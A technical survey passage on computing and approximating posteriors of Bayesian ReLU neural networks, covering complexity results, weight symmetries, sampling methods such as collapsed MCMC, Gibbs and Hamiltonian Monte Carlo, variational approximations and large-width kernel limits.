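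*A Cubic Algorithm for Computing Gaussian Volume* gives a randomised method for estimating the Gaussian probability of a convex region, and the computation required grows roughly as the cube of the dimension. Each activation pattern defines a convex region, so the method can estimate the probability of a single region even for fairly large networks. The obstacle is that there are too many regions, and it is not known which ones matter.

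The other theorems concern training, the search for the best weights. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) recounts a proof by Goel and colleagues that training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU with no hidden neurons, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. That proof needs the input dimension to grow. Froese and Hertrich removed this condition for two-layer ReLU networks with biases in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023). They proved that deciding whether p hidden units can fit n points exactly is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs.

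Froese and Hertrich's proof encodes a logic puzzle as a data set. Four ReLU units can form a "levee", a function that is zero everywhere except along a straight stripe, where it rises to 1, stays there and falls again. To fit every data point, each group of four units must form a levee at one of a few angles. Each angle represents one choice in the puzzle, so finding weights that fit every point amounts to solving it. Because it is hard to decide even whether zero error is possible, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible error, unless P = NP. They leave open what happens if a small additive error is allowed.

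The best general algorithm for exact training, by Arora and colleagues, takes about 2^p n^(dp) steps, times a polynomial in the length of the input. The factor n^(dp) is roughly the number of activation patterns for p units with biases. Froese and Hertrich's theorem implies that the exponential dependence on p is probably unavoidable, even for two-dimensional inputs.

Bertschinger and colleagues proved that training networks with two inputs and two outputs is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Training them is therefore probably harder than any problem in NP.

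A limiting argument connects these theorems to posterior averaging, which none of them addresses directly. As the noise variance γ² shrinks towards zero, the probability density of the outputs shrinks no faster than a power of γ if some setting of the weights fits the data exactly. If the smallest possible squared error is instead E > 0, the density shrinks at least as fast as exp(−E/(2γ²)) times a power of γ. Anyone who could compute this density for arbitrarily small noise could therefore tell whether an exact fit exists. The argument needs noise far smaller than in any real data set, so it leaves open how hard the average is to compute at ordinary noise levels.

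The training theorems are also of little use for wide networks. If p is at least n, some setting of the weights fits any data exactly, so Froese and Hertrich assume p < n. For sufficiently wide two-layer networks with a penalty on the weights, *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* reformulates training as a convex problem that can be solved in polynomial time when d is fixed. Such a penalty corresponds to Gaussian priors on the weights, so the peak of the posterior can be computable even when nobody has a formula for the average over the posterior.

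The remaining claims are practical. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) states the usual view that the integral over a neural network's weights has no closed form and must be approximated. This claim concerns known formulas and is separate from the complexity theorems. *Position* (2026) reports that common samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability, and that many had to process the whole data set at every step. Better algorithms can overcome these problems, and no theorem rules that out.

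### Weights that stay uncertain when the function is known

Different hidden weights can also compute exactly the same function, which gives the posterior several shapes that no Gaussian has.

Relabelling the hidden units does not change the network's function, so five distinct units have 5! = 120 equivalent arrangements. Multiplying θ_j by a positive number c and dividing w_j by c also leaves the function unchanged, so w = 1, θ = 2 and w = 2, θ = 1 give the same output. If the network has more units than it needs, one unit can also split into several. For example, a unit with w = θ = 1.414 contributes a slope of 2, while two units with w = θ = 0.707 and w = θ = 1.225 contribute slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the same function. The sum of squared weights is 4 in both cases, so a Gaussian prior gives the two networks equal density.

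The Gaussian prior density does change when a unit's weights are rescaled. Kobialka and colleagues show that the prior favours balanced units, whose hidden and readout weights have equal length. In the one-unit network, the most probable point on the curve wθ = 2 is w = θ = √2 ≈ 1.414.

A preference is not a constraint, however. Suppose unlimited data at x = 1 establish that wθ is exactly 2 and that θ is positive. The function is then known at every input. The posterior density of θ is proportional to

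(1/θ) exp(−θ²/2 − 2/θ²)

which has mean 1.49 and standard deviation 0.49. More data will never narrow it.

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, states the general principle that if the posterior concentrates on weights that all compute one function, the variance of the function's values goes to zero, but the covariance of the weights need not. For a network with exactly as many units as the true function, Rügamer concludes that the posterior becomes an equal mixture of p! points, the relabelled copies of the solution with the smallest squared weights. This limit requires the prior to tighten as n grows, but more slowly than the data accumulate. With a fixed prior, the weights also stay spread out along the rescaling curves, as the one-unit calculation shows. The variance within one relabelled copy did vanish in Rügamer's simulations, but each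 chain of samples started at a penalised optimum, which may have kept it close to the balanced solution.

When a network has more units than it needs, k units can together reproduce one true unit, with unit m contributing a share c_m and the shares summing to one. The shares can vary continuously without changing the function or the sum of squared weights. Kobialka and colleagues show that the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameter (d + 1)/2, where d is the number of inputs. This parameter matches the prior, because a unit without a bias has d + 1 Gaussian weights, and the units' shares of their total squared length follow the same distribution. With five inputs and two units, each unit's share averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19.

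The exact solutions occupy zero volume in weight space, so conditioning on them requires choosing how to approach them. Both papers use a thin tube of uniform width around the solutions with the smallest squared weights, and fix which units copy which. The Dirichlet law describes that construction, not the whole posterior. Rügamer checked the law on networks with 10, 20 and 40 units trained on data from a five-unit network, and the sampled shares closely matched the formula.

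Which true unit each network unit copies is also a discrete choice. Four units can represent a two-unit function in 14 ways if each true unit has at least one copy. Each way corresponds to a separate continuous surface, and moving from one surface to another requires some unit's share to pass through zero.

Relabelling a network's hidden units gives copies that make the same contribution as the original to both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, so we can count one copy and ignore the rest. After integration over w, the 3.2 million combinations for five units fall into 42,504 groups whose members contribute identically. The groups differ in what the network computes, and no symmetry removes those differences, so symmetries are not the main reason predictions lack a formula.

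Persistent uncertainty in the weights therefore differs from persistent uncertainty in the prediction. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, draws this contrast with Rügamer and gives an example of persistent uncertainty in the prediction. All the training inputs are 0, where the labels are coin flips, and the label at input 1 equals an unknown bit. No amount of data at 0 reveals the bit, but a single observation at 1 does. A hidden unit that is off at every training point, like the second unit in the earlier two-unit example, behaves the same way.

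### Exact results that are not posteriors

Exact posteriors exist for a finite list of hidden weights and in some large-network limits. Most other exact formulas for finite ReLU networks describe a distribution other than the posterior.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derive the exact distribution of a network's output before any data, for any width and depth. For two layers without biases, the reason is simple. Each unit is on with probability one half, so the number r of active units follows a binomial distribution. Given r, the output is Gaussian with a random variance, which for standard normal weights and an input of length 1 is chi-squared with r degrees of freedom. Integrating over that variance gives a known special function for each r:

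- With no active units, the output is exactly zero. This has probability 2^(−p).
- With one active unit, the density is K₀(|f|)/π, where K₀ is a Bessel function with a sharp peak at zero.
- With two active units, the density is exp(−|f|)/2.

For deeper networks the terms are Meijer G-functions, a broad family that includes the Bessel functions.

This distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, is 3 + 15/p for a two-layer network with p hidden units, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The kurtosis is 18 for one unit and 3.15 for 100 units, consistent with the Gaussian limit at infinite width.

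For one unit and one data point, the formula supplies the normalising constant in Bayes' rule. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the one-unit prior gives a density of 0.0226 at y = 2, which matches the constant found above. With more training points, Bayes' rule needs the joint distribution of the outputs at all of them, but the theorem of Noci and colleagues covers only one input at a time. A joint formula would have to track which units are on at which points, so it would again depend on the activation patterns.

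Kobialka and colleagues prove an exact identity about the full posterior itself, though it yields only one number. For a two-layer network without biases, let τ² be the prior variance of the hidden weights. Then, whatever the data,

E[Σ_j |θ_j|²]/τ² − E[|w|²]/s² = p(d − 1)

Scaling all the hidden weights by a positive factor changes the output in the same way as scaling all the readout weights by that factor, so the derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the factor is the same for both groups. Integration by parts shows that, for each group, the posterior average of this derivative plus that of the weights' total squared size, in units of the prior variance, equals the number of weights in the group. Subtracting the readout equation from the hidden-weight equation cancels the derivative, so the two average squared sizes differ by pd − p. The identity is a useful check on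 a sampler, but it does not involve y and cannot supply a prediction.

Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, hold all the weights fixed and let the input be random. If the input follows a mixture of Gaussians, the probability of each activation pattern is a Gaussian integral over a region where every variable has a fixed sign. The output is then a mixture of truncated Gaussians, the same structure as the posterior of the hidden weights for a fixed readout. But the random vector has d entries instead of pd, and the pattern depends on one input instead of n. Their formula describes how a trained network responds to noisy inputs, while accounting for uncertainty about its weights would require the larger sum over activation patterns on all n inputs.

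## Sampling and approximating the full posterior

Nobody has a usable formula for the integral that normalises the posterior of the hidden weights, but p(Θ)L(Θ) is easy to compute for any single Θ. Markov chain Monte Carlo uses only the ratio of this product at two settings of the weights, so the integral cancels. The sampling error shrinks as the chain runs longer. Faster methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, which introduces an error that longer computation does not remove.

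### Collapsed sampling

The Gaussian formula integrates out the readout weights for every Θ, so a chain only has to move through the hidden weights. Statisticians call this collapsed sampling. With a fixed number of units, it works like this:

1. Draw Θ from the prior and compute its marginal likelihood L(Θ).
2. Pick a unit at random and propose new hidden weights for it, either a fresh draw from the prior or the current weights plus a small Gaussian step. Call the result Θ'.
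3. After a fresh draw, move to Θ' with probability min(1, L(Θ')/L(Θ)). After a Gaussian step, multiply the ratio by p(Θ')/p(Θ) first.
4. If the move fails, stay at Θ and count it again. Return to step 2.
5. Discard the early part of the run. At each remaining Θ, compute the Gaussian prediction for fixed features, and average these Gaussians with equal weights.

If Θ already follows the posterior, the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule makes moves from Θ to Θ' as frequent as moves back, so the posterior is the chain's long-run distribution. The result resembles the mixture over a finite list of prior draws, but the chain tends to move toward hidden weights with a high marginal likelihood, so it does not depend on a prior draw landing near them.

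The one-unit network f(x) = w·max(0, θx), with the observation y = 2 at x = 1, shows the benefit of collapsing. The collapsed chain accepts a proposed step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 with probability 0.37. A chain that also samples w might be at w = 2 and θ = 1, which fits the observation exactly. Moving θ to 2 with w fixed would double the output to 4, so the chain would accept the step with probability only 0.00007. The collapsed chain avoids this problem because L(2) averages over readout weights, including the smaller ones that fit the observation when θ = 2.

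Nguyen and colleagues used a collapsed sampler for the Gaussian-prior simulations in their work on contraction. Their networks have one input, biases and a random number of units up to 64, so a quarter of the proposals add or remove a unit. They run 16 chains in parallel, with the likelihood raised to powers from 0 to 0.9, and propose swaps between neighbouring chains every fifth iteration. The chain at power 0 samples the prior and moves freely, and the swaps pass its states to chains that might otherwise stay stuck. Only the states at power 0.9 are used for prediction, so the target is the fractional posterior.

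Collapsing requires a Gaussian prior on the readout. For uniform and Student t priors, Nguyen and colleagues kept the readout weights w in the chain and updated them one at a time. They lengthened each run until it passed a set of convergence checks. The slowest fit, with a uniform prior and 4,096 data points, required eight independent sets of 16 chains and 12.3 million iterations per set.

### Gibbs sampling with noise inside the network

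Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, change the model so that no proposal ever fails. They add Gaussian noise to each unit's weighted sum and again to its output. For two layers, the model is

z_ij = θ_j·x_i + noise of variance δ₁

a_ij = max(0, z_ij) + noise of variance δ₂

y_i = Σ_j w_j a_ij + noise of variance γ²

The sampler treats every z_ij and a_ij as an extra unknown and redraws one group of unknowns at a time, given all the others. This is Gibbs sampling, and each group has a simple distribution:

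- The hidden weights of unit j follow from a Bayesian linear regression of its z_ij on the inputs, so they are Gaussian.
- The readout weights follow from the fixed-feature formula, with a_ij in place of the features.
- The p values a_ij for one data point are jointly Gaussian.
- Each z_ij has a one-dimensional density in two pieces. Below zero the ReLU output is constant, so the density is a truncated Gaussian centred on θ_j·x_i. Above zero it is a truncated Gaussian that also depends on a_ij.

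For example, if θ_j·x_i = −0.5, a_ij = 0.3 and δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.1, the piece below zero has probability 0.93 and the piece above zero has probability 0.07. The sampler picks a piece with these probabilities and draws from it, so a unit can switch on or off at a data point in a single update.

The method has no step size to tune, but it must store 2np extra numbers. With 2,084 data points and 10 units, that is 41,680 numbers for a network with 521 weights and biases. In the long run the method samples the noisy model's posterior exactly, but this posterior matches the ordinary one only as δ₁ and δ₂ go to zero. As they shrink, each z_ij and a_ij nearly determine one another, so every update moves them only slightly and the chain mixes more slowly.

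Piccioli and colleagues compared it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes distant moves by simulating a particle that slides over the log-posterior surface, and with a Langevin sampler, which takes one noisy gradient step at a time. They generated 72 data sets from random ReLU networks with 50 inputs and 10 hidden units, and gave each run five and a half hours. These are the average times for the runs that reached equilibrium:

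| Sampler | Model | Time to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian | ordinary | 130 s |
| Langevin | ordinary | 2,700 s |
| Gibbs | noisy | 3,200 s |
| Hamiltonian | noisy | 12,500 s |

The Hamiltonian sampler on the ordinary model was by far the fastest when it reached equilibrium, but it did so about 20% less often than the Gibbs sampler. All the samplers failed more often as the noise variance fell.

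They generated the labels themselves, which let them test whether a run had reached equilibrium. If one draws weights from the prior and then draws labels from the network with those weights, the weights are an exact sample from the posterior given those labels. A chain started at those weights is therefore in equilibrium from the beginning. A second chain, started elsewhere, has converged only once its test error matches that of the first.

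The usual convergence check compares several chains using a statistic called R-hat, which approaches 1 when the chains look alike. In one experiment, R-hat was close to 1 even though two chains from random starting points were stuck on the same plateau, with a test error of about 0.001, well above that of the chain started at the true weights. Nguyen and colleagues used R-hat, with a limit of 1.10, as one of their convergence checks, and they acknowledge that passing it does not prove that the chains found every mode. Comparing chains with one started at the true weights is a stricter test, but it needs synthetic labels, so it cannot certify a run on real data.

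### Splitting the posterior into log-concave pieces

None of these samplers has a proven bound on how long it must run. Such bounds exist mainly for log-concave densities, which have a single hump and whose logarithm never curves upward. Known algorithms sample these densities in a number of steps that grows as a low power of the dimension. The posterior of the hidden weights is generally not log-concave. *Rapid Bayesian computation and estimation for neural networks via log-concave coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this posterior is a mixture of log-concave densities and the distribution over the mixture's components is also log-concave.

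Fixing every readout weight at V/p or −V/p, for a chosen constant V, leaves only Θ unknown. The curvature of the log posterior then has two parts. One comes from the slopes of the units and is always downward. The other is a sum of products of residuals, readout weights and the activation function's second derivative, and it can be upward.

To cancel the upward part, they introduce an auxiliary variable for every data point and unit:

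ξ_ij = θ_j·x_i + Gaussian noise of variance 1/ρ

Conditioning on ξ adds −(ρ/2)(ξ_ij − θ_j·x_i)² to the log density of Θ for each i and j. This term curves downward, and for large enough ρ it outweighs the upward curvature of the original log density, so Θ given ξ is log-concave. To sample Θ, one draws ξ from its marginal distribution and then Θ given ξ. The auxiliary variables resemble z_ij in the noisy network, but ξ is not used to generate y, so the posterior of Θ is unchanged.

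The harder step is to show that ξ itself has a log-concave distribution. This holds if, given ξ, no unit-length combination of the sums θ_j·x_i has variance above 1/ρ. McDonald and Barron establish this, after excluding a set of very unlikely values of ξ, under the following conditions:

- Each unit's hidden weights have a uniform prior over all vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1.
- All inputs lie between −1 and 1.
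- The activation function is zero at zero, and its value and first two derivatives are bounded.
- pd ≥ A(βn)², where β is the factor that multiplies half the squared error in the log posterior. For the ordinary posterior, β = 1/γ².
- p·log(2pd/δ) ≤ βn, where δ is the probability of the excluded values and is at most 0.05.

The squared ReLU and tanh qualify, but the plain ReLU does not, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and its second derivative has no finite bound there. Rounding off the corner with a parabola of width ε makes the second derivative finite, at 1/ε, but A then grows roughly as 1/ε².

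The conditions are also very restrictive. Suppose V = 1, the outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded by 1. The constant A is then about 780 in the proof, although the main theorem gives about 480. With 100 data points and β = 1, the network needs about 7.8 million hidden weights. The last condition allows at most five hidden units, so there must be more than 1.5 million input columns. With a ReLU rounded over a width of 0.1, the network needs about 510 million hidden weights.

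McDonald and Barron point out that repeating the input columns can always reach the required size without changing the set of possible functions. However, it does change the prior. The effective weight on an original input becomes the sum of the weights on its copies, and with L copies the prior variance of this sum falls roughly as 1/L. Going from 10 columns to 1.5 million makes the prior standard deviation several hundred times smaller, so the prior concentrates each unit's weighted sum much more tightly around zero.

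The bound is probably loose. They conjecture that, given ξ, the hidden weights vary no more than under the prior. In that case pd would only have to grow in proportion to βn, and the example would need 400 hidden weights instead of 7.8 million. Their earlier paper, *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024), proves the corresponding statement for Gaussian priors, in a method that adds one unit at a time to fit the residuals of the previous fit. The method works in any dimension but requires a small prior variance, and it samples a series of simpler posteriors instead of the joint posterior of all the units.

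The result also covers only computing time, and McDonald and Barron have not yet worked out a concrete algorithm. McDonald's doctoral thesis bounds the prediction error for a discrete version of the prior, but the grid of weights must be coarse for that bound and fine for fast sampling. McDonald and Barron say they could not obtain the bound and fast sampling together.

### Long Hamiltonian runs and the cold posterior effect

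Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has been the reference method for ordinary networks of any size since Neal's thesis. ReLU units complicate it because the log posterior has a kink wherever θ_j·x_i = 0. *Numerical Generalized Randomized Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for piecewise smooth target densities* recounts a 2024 argument by Dinh and colleagues that the standard algorithm still samples the right distribution, but much less efficiently. On a smooth posterior, the simulation error over a whole trajectory shrinks as the square of the step size. A step across a kink adds an error proportional to the step size, so the algorithm rejects more proposals.

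The remedy in that paper is to find when the trajectory reaches a kink, stop there, and continue with the gradient of the next region. In a test with two inputs, two hidden units and 100 data points, ten independent runs gave similar samples and estimated the noise standard deviation as 0.102, close to the true value of 0.1. A network has np such boundaries, one for each pair of hidden unit and data point. The work of tracking them grows quickly, since there are 200 in this test but a million with 100 units and 10,000 data points.

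*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes the best-known long sampling runs, which applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to deep image and text classifiers on hundreds of specialised processors. The work was partly a response to the cold posterior effect, which Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported in 2020. They found that sharpening the posterior, by raising its density to a power 1/T with T below 1, improved the predictions of Bayesian networks. This is puzzling because the unmodified posterior, T = 1, should be the best choice if the model is right.

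For fixed features, raising the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T multiplies both s² and γ² by T. Their ratio stays the same, so the mean does not change, but the readout variance is multiplied by T. Cooling (T < 1) therefore helps only if the error bars were too wide, as Baek and colleagues found in wide networks with little noise. When the hidden weights are uncertain too, cooling concentrates the posterior on the hidden weights that fit best, so the mean can change.

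The 2021 runs found little sign of the cold posterior effect at T = 1 and traced most of it to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Noci et al. (2021) found that augmentation, carefully curated labels or a poor prior could each produce the effect alone, and concluded that it was unlikely to have a single cause. On that reading, the effect results from a wrong model and is not evidence against Bayes' rule.

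Recent theoretical work tempers the posterior in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues raise the likelihood to the power 0.9 because their proof of contraction fails at 1. McDonald and Barron's size condition is easier to meet with a small β, which flattens the posterior. Neither choice is meant to improve predictions. The stuck chains described in *Position* (2026) remain an obstacle to sampling.

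### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Because sampling takes so long, many people fit a simple distribution to the posterior instead. Variational inference picks the member of a chosen family that is closest to the posterior in KL divergence. The most common family is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Another popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off hidden units at prediction time and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty.

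Foong and Burt (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, neither method can be much more uncertain between two clusters of data than at the clusters. For the mean-field Gaussian, suppose that a line segment from x₁ to x₂ passes through the origin, and that x lies on it and is closer to the origin than either end. Then

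Var f(x) ≤ Var f(x₁) + Var f(x₂)

A second version of the theorem covers segments that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. The theorem does not cover every pair of clusters, but people usually centre their inputs before training, which often puts the origin between the clusters.

The first version has a short proof. Under a mean-field distribution the units are independent, so the variance of f is the sum of the units' variances, plus a constant if the output has a bias. Unit j's weighted sum is Gaussian, with a mean that changes linearly along the segment and a variance that grows with distance from the origin. The variance of the unit's contribution to f increases with both this mean and this variance. Moving from x towards either end raises the variance of the weighted sum, and in at least one direction the mean does not fall. Each unit therefore has at least as much variance at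 one of the ends as at x, and summing over the units gives the bound.

If the standard deviation of f is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 between them, however far apart they are. The bound is tighter for dropout, where the hidden weights are fixed and the variance of f is a constant times Σ_j w_j² max(0, θ_j·x)². Each term is convex along any line, so the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points.

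The exact posterior avoids this because its weights depend on one another. Suppose a single unit f(x) = w·max(0, x − c) must equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. A bend at c = 0 with w = 0.5 fits both points, as does a bend at c = 1 with w = 1. If these two solutions are equally likely, f(2) is always 1, but f(1) is either 0.5 or 0, with a variance of 0.0625. A mean-field distribution treats w and c as independent. If it gives each the same two values with equal probability, f(2) can be 0.5, 1 or 2, with a variance of 0.30, even though the data fix it at 1. To fit the data, the approximation must make at least one of the weights nearly certain, which removes most of the uncertainty between the data points.

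*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates the same mechanism with a network of two hidden units. In samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the bends move between two data points and the predictions spread out there. Foong and Burt likewise find strong experimental evidence that exact inference does not share the defect, so the fault lies with the approximation, not the model. A fixed draw of features with no bends in the gap has a similar problem because it rules out the alternative bends from the start.

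The theorem's limits need not apply to deeper networks. Foong and Burt prove that, with more hidden layers, both families contain distributions with flexible uncertainty, but in their experiments variational inference could still miss it. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more encouraging example, in which a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units shows clear uncertainty between clusters, while a one-layer network shows little. The thesis cautions that its one-layer fit does not prove that all one-layer networks behave this way. Its three-layer fit shows only that good solutions exist and that training can find one.

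### The exact output of a random hidden layer

Random-feature models fix the hidden weights and treat the readout weights as uncertain. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) instead fix the readout weights, give the hidden weights a distribution that makes the units independent, and compute the distribution of f(x) without sampling.

Their tool is the characteristic function of a random variable, E[exp(itX)], where i is the square root of −1. It determines the distribution completely, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of their characteristic functions. If the hidden weights and biases are Gaussian, the weighted sum of unit j at x is Gaussian, with some mean m_j and variance σ_j². The characteristic function of f(x) is then

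Π_j C_j(w_j t)

C_j(t) = G(−m_j/σ_j) + exp(i m_j t − σ_j²t²/2) · G(m_j/σ_j + iσ_j t)

Here G is the cumulative Gaussian, extended to complex numbers. The first term of C_j is the probability that the unit is off and outputs zero. The second term is the integral of exp(itz) times the Gaussian density over positive z. A numerical Fourier transform turns the product into a density for f(x). Other weight distributions work too, though C_j may then need a numerical integral.

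Older sampling-free methods match a Gaussian to the mean and variance of f(x), which can be very inaccurate in the tails. For example, a single unit with m = −1, σ = 1 and readout weight 1 is on 16% of the time, and its output exceeds 2 with probability 0.00135. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives that event a probability of about 10⁻¹³. Adding many units brings the sum closer to a Gaussian, but slowly in the tails.

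Thompson and colleagues measured the error on a small data set on building energy use. They used the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At 128 hidden units, the distance between the distributions from Monte Carlo sampling and from a Gaussian method called deterministic variational inference averaged 0.017 over the test inputs and was 0.064 at the worst input. The characteristic-function method matched the samples at every width from 8 to 256.

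The method computes the output exactly, but under an approximate posterior. Thompson and colleagues use variational inference with independent units to find the distribution of the hidden weights, and they compare their results with samples from that same distribution. In one experiment, they trained a network on a sine curve with no data between −1 and 1. The Gaussian methods understated the spread in the gap, while the method of Thompson and colleagues agreed with the samples. This comparison does not show whether the spread is as large as under the true posterior. For a fixed readout, the true posterior of Θ is a mixture of truncated Gaussians in which the units generally depend on one another. Thompson and colleagues consider the missing correlations the greatest limitation of their approach and cite the work on in-between uncertainty.

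For regression with Gaussian noise, the exact shape of the distribution of f(x) does not affect training, because the objective depends only on its mean and variance. The exact calculation is more useful when outputs are skewed. On French motor insurance claims, the Gaussian method underestimated the probability of a claim above 80,000 euros from accident-prone drivers by a factor of about 10⁸ relative to the exact calculation. Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples did no better, and it needed 10¹¹ samples to match the exact result.

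The results on standard benchmarks were more mixed. On CIFAR-100, the method's calibration error was 3.1%, compared with 4.8% for the next best method. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.5%, about the same as an ordinary network's and worse than the 1.3% of a last-layer Laplace approximation. Across eight regression data sets, the method tied for second on held-out likelihood, slightly behind an ensemble of five networks that took 1.9 times as much computation to train.

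## Large-network limits in which the full posterior can be solved

A prediction depends on the hidden weights only through the outputs of the hidden units, and in a large network mostly through averages over many units. The posterior of these averages can be far simpler than that of the weights. The marginal likelihood depends on Θ only through the n-by-n matrix K_Θ = s²ΦΦᵀ. With s² = 1/p, each entry of K_Θ is an average over the p hidden units.

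### Infinite width

As p grows with the number of data points n fixed, K_Θ approaches the infinite-width kernel matrix K (the arc-cosine kernel, for ReLU units). Nearly every prior draw of Θ then has the same marginal likelihood, so inferring the hidden weights gives the same prediction as fixing them at random. The exact prediction is the kernel form of the readout formula with K as the kernel. The outputs y affect its mean but not its variance.

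This argument fails if n grows with p at a fixed ratio n/p. Multiplying K_Θ by a factor q changes the log marginal likelihood by an amount proportional to n, while the prior penalty for the change is proportional to p. Neither dominates, so the data can shift the scale of the kernel.

### Linear hidden units: exact at any size

Without the ReLU, this shift can be computed exactly. If unit j outputs θ_j·x, the network computes f(x) = u·x with u = Σ_j w_jθ_j. For given readout weights and standard Gaussian hidden weights, u is Gaussian with covariance qI, where q = |w|². When each readout weight has prior variance s² = 1/p, q is a chi-squared variable with p degrees of freedom, divided by p, so it has mean 1 and variance 2/p. The network is therefore a Bayesian linear regression with unknown prior variance q. For any n, d and p, its posterior predictive is a mixture of Gaussians over the single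 variable q.

For example, with d = 2 and one noiseless observation, y = 2 at x = (1, 0), the prediction at (0, 1) has mean 0 and variance equal to the posterior mean of q. An output of 2 is two standard deviations from zero under q = 1, so observing it makes larger values of q more probable. The variance is 1.91 with two hidden units, 1.03 with 100 and 1 with infinitely many. If the output had been 0, the variances for the same three widths would be 0.5, 0.99 and 1.

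Deeper linear networks have one such factor per hidden layer, and the factors multiply. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, trace the exact formulas to earlier work that expressed them with Meijer G-functions.

### A rescaled kernel for ReLU units

For ReLU units, the density of y given Θ can be written as a Fourier integral over a vector t of n numbers. Θ enters this integral only through

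tᵀK_Θt = (1/p) Σ_j ( Σ_i t_i max(0, θ_j·x_i) )²

This is an average of p independent squares. If the inner sums were Gaussian with mean zero, the average would be tᵀKt times the same random factor q as in the linear network. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues assume that q also has this distribution in nonlinear networks, and call this the equivalent Wishart ansatz, after the distribution of matrices built from Gaussian vectors. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) had already used a Gaussian approximation to derive a similar theory for one hidden layer.

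The average over all the hidden weights then becomes an integral over q. Given the data, the density of q is roughly proportional to exp(−pS(q)/2), with

S(q) = q − log q + (1/p) [ log det(I + qK/γ²) + yᵀ(qK + γ²I)⁻¹y ]

The terms q − log q come from the prior. The bracket is −2 times the log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process with kernel qK, up to a constant. When n and p are large, the density concentrates at the value q* that minimises S, and the prediction is Gaussian with

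- mean = q*k(x)ᵀ(q*K + γ²I)⁻¹y
- variance of f(x) = q*k(x, x) − q*²k(x)ᵀ(q*K + γ²I)⁻¹k(x)

Here k is the infinite-width kernel, and the variance for a new observation is larger by γ². These formulas are the same as for a fixed kernel, except that the prior variance of the readout is multiplied by q*.

As γ² goes to zero, q* cancels from the mean and simply multiplies the variance. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives

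1 − q = (n/p)(1 − r/q), with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/n

which is the equation that El Harzli and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Bayesian Treatment of the Spectrum of the Empirical Kernel*, use for one hidden layer. The number r measures how large the outputs are compared with what the kernel predicts, and it averages 1 if y comes from the Gaussian process prior. Solving the quadratic gives these values of q*:

| n/p | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
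|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.84 |

As n/p grows, q* approaches r, the scale that maximises the marginal likelihood of the Gaussian process. Finite width thus partly has the effect of tuning s². An infinitely wide network can be tuned in the same way, since multiplying its prior variance by q* gives the same predictions as the finite network. This fits the argument in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) that overparametrised finite fully connected networks with one hidden layer cannot outperform infinite-width kernels.

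### Which steps are proved

The readout weights can be integrated out exactly at any size. Given the ansatz, concentration at q* follows from a standard large-deviations theorem, provided that the two data-dependent terms of S converge as n grows. The ansatz has not been proved for ReLU units.

The ansatz is also false for some vectors t. If t has a single nonzero entry, the inner sum is one ReLU output, which is far from Gaussian. The ansatz then gives the network's prior output at one input a kurtosis of 3 + 6/p, while the exact value from Noci and colleagues is 3 + 15/p. It should be more accurate when t is spread over many data points, because the inner sum then has many terms. The ansatz also ignores the positive average of ReLU outputs. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues argue that this stops mattering as n grows, and they found small differences only at about n = 50.

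El Harzli and Cuenca Grau present a theorem that the rescaling holds if and only if, for given eigenvalues, some hidden weights can produce a kernel matrix with any chosen eigenvectors. ReLU units fail this condition. With two training points, a matrix whose larger eigenvalue lies along (1, −1) has a negative off-diagonal entry, but products of ReLU outputs are never negative. The proof also assumes that all reachable eigenvectors are equally probable, which does not follow from their being reachable. For ReLU networks, the rescaled kernel is therefore an approximation that needs testing against samples from the posterior.

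### Tests against posterior samples

*Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on networks with one hidden layer and an S-shaped activation. The experiments ran long Langevin chains on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the expected squared error of a posterior sample, which is the squared error of the posterior mean plus the posterior variance. With 1,000 training points, finite networks did better than the infinite-width limit on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicted. Only the narrowest networks deviated from the theory, and the deviations were small.

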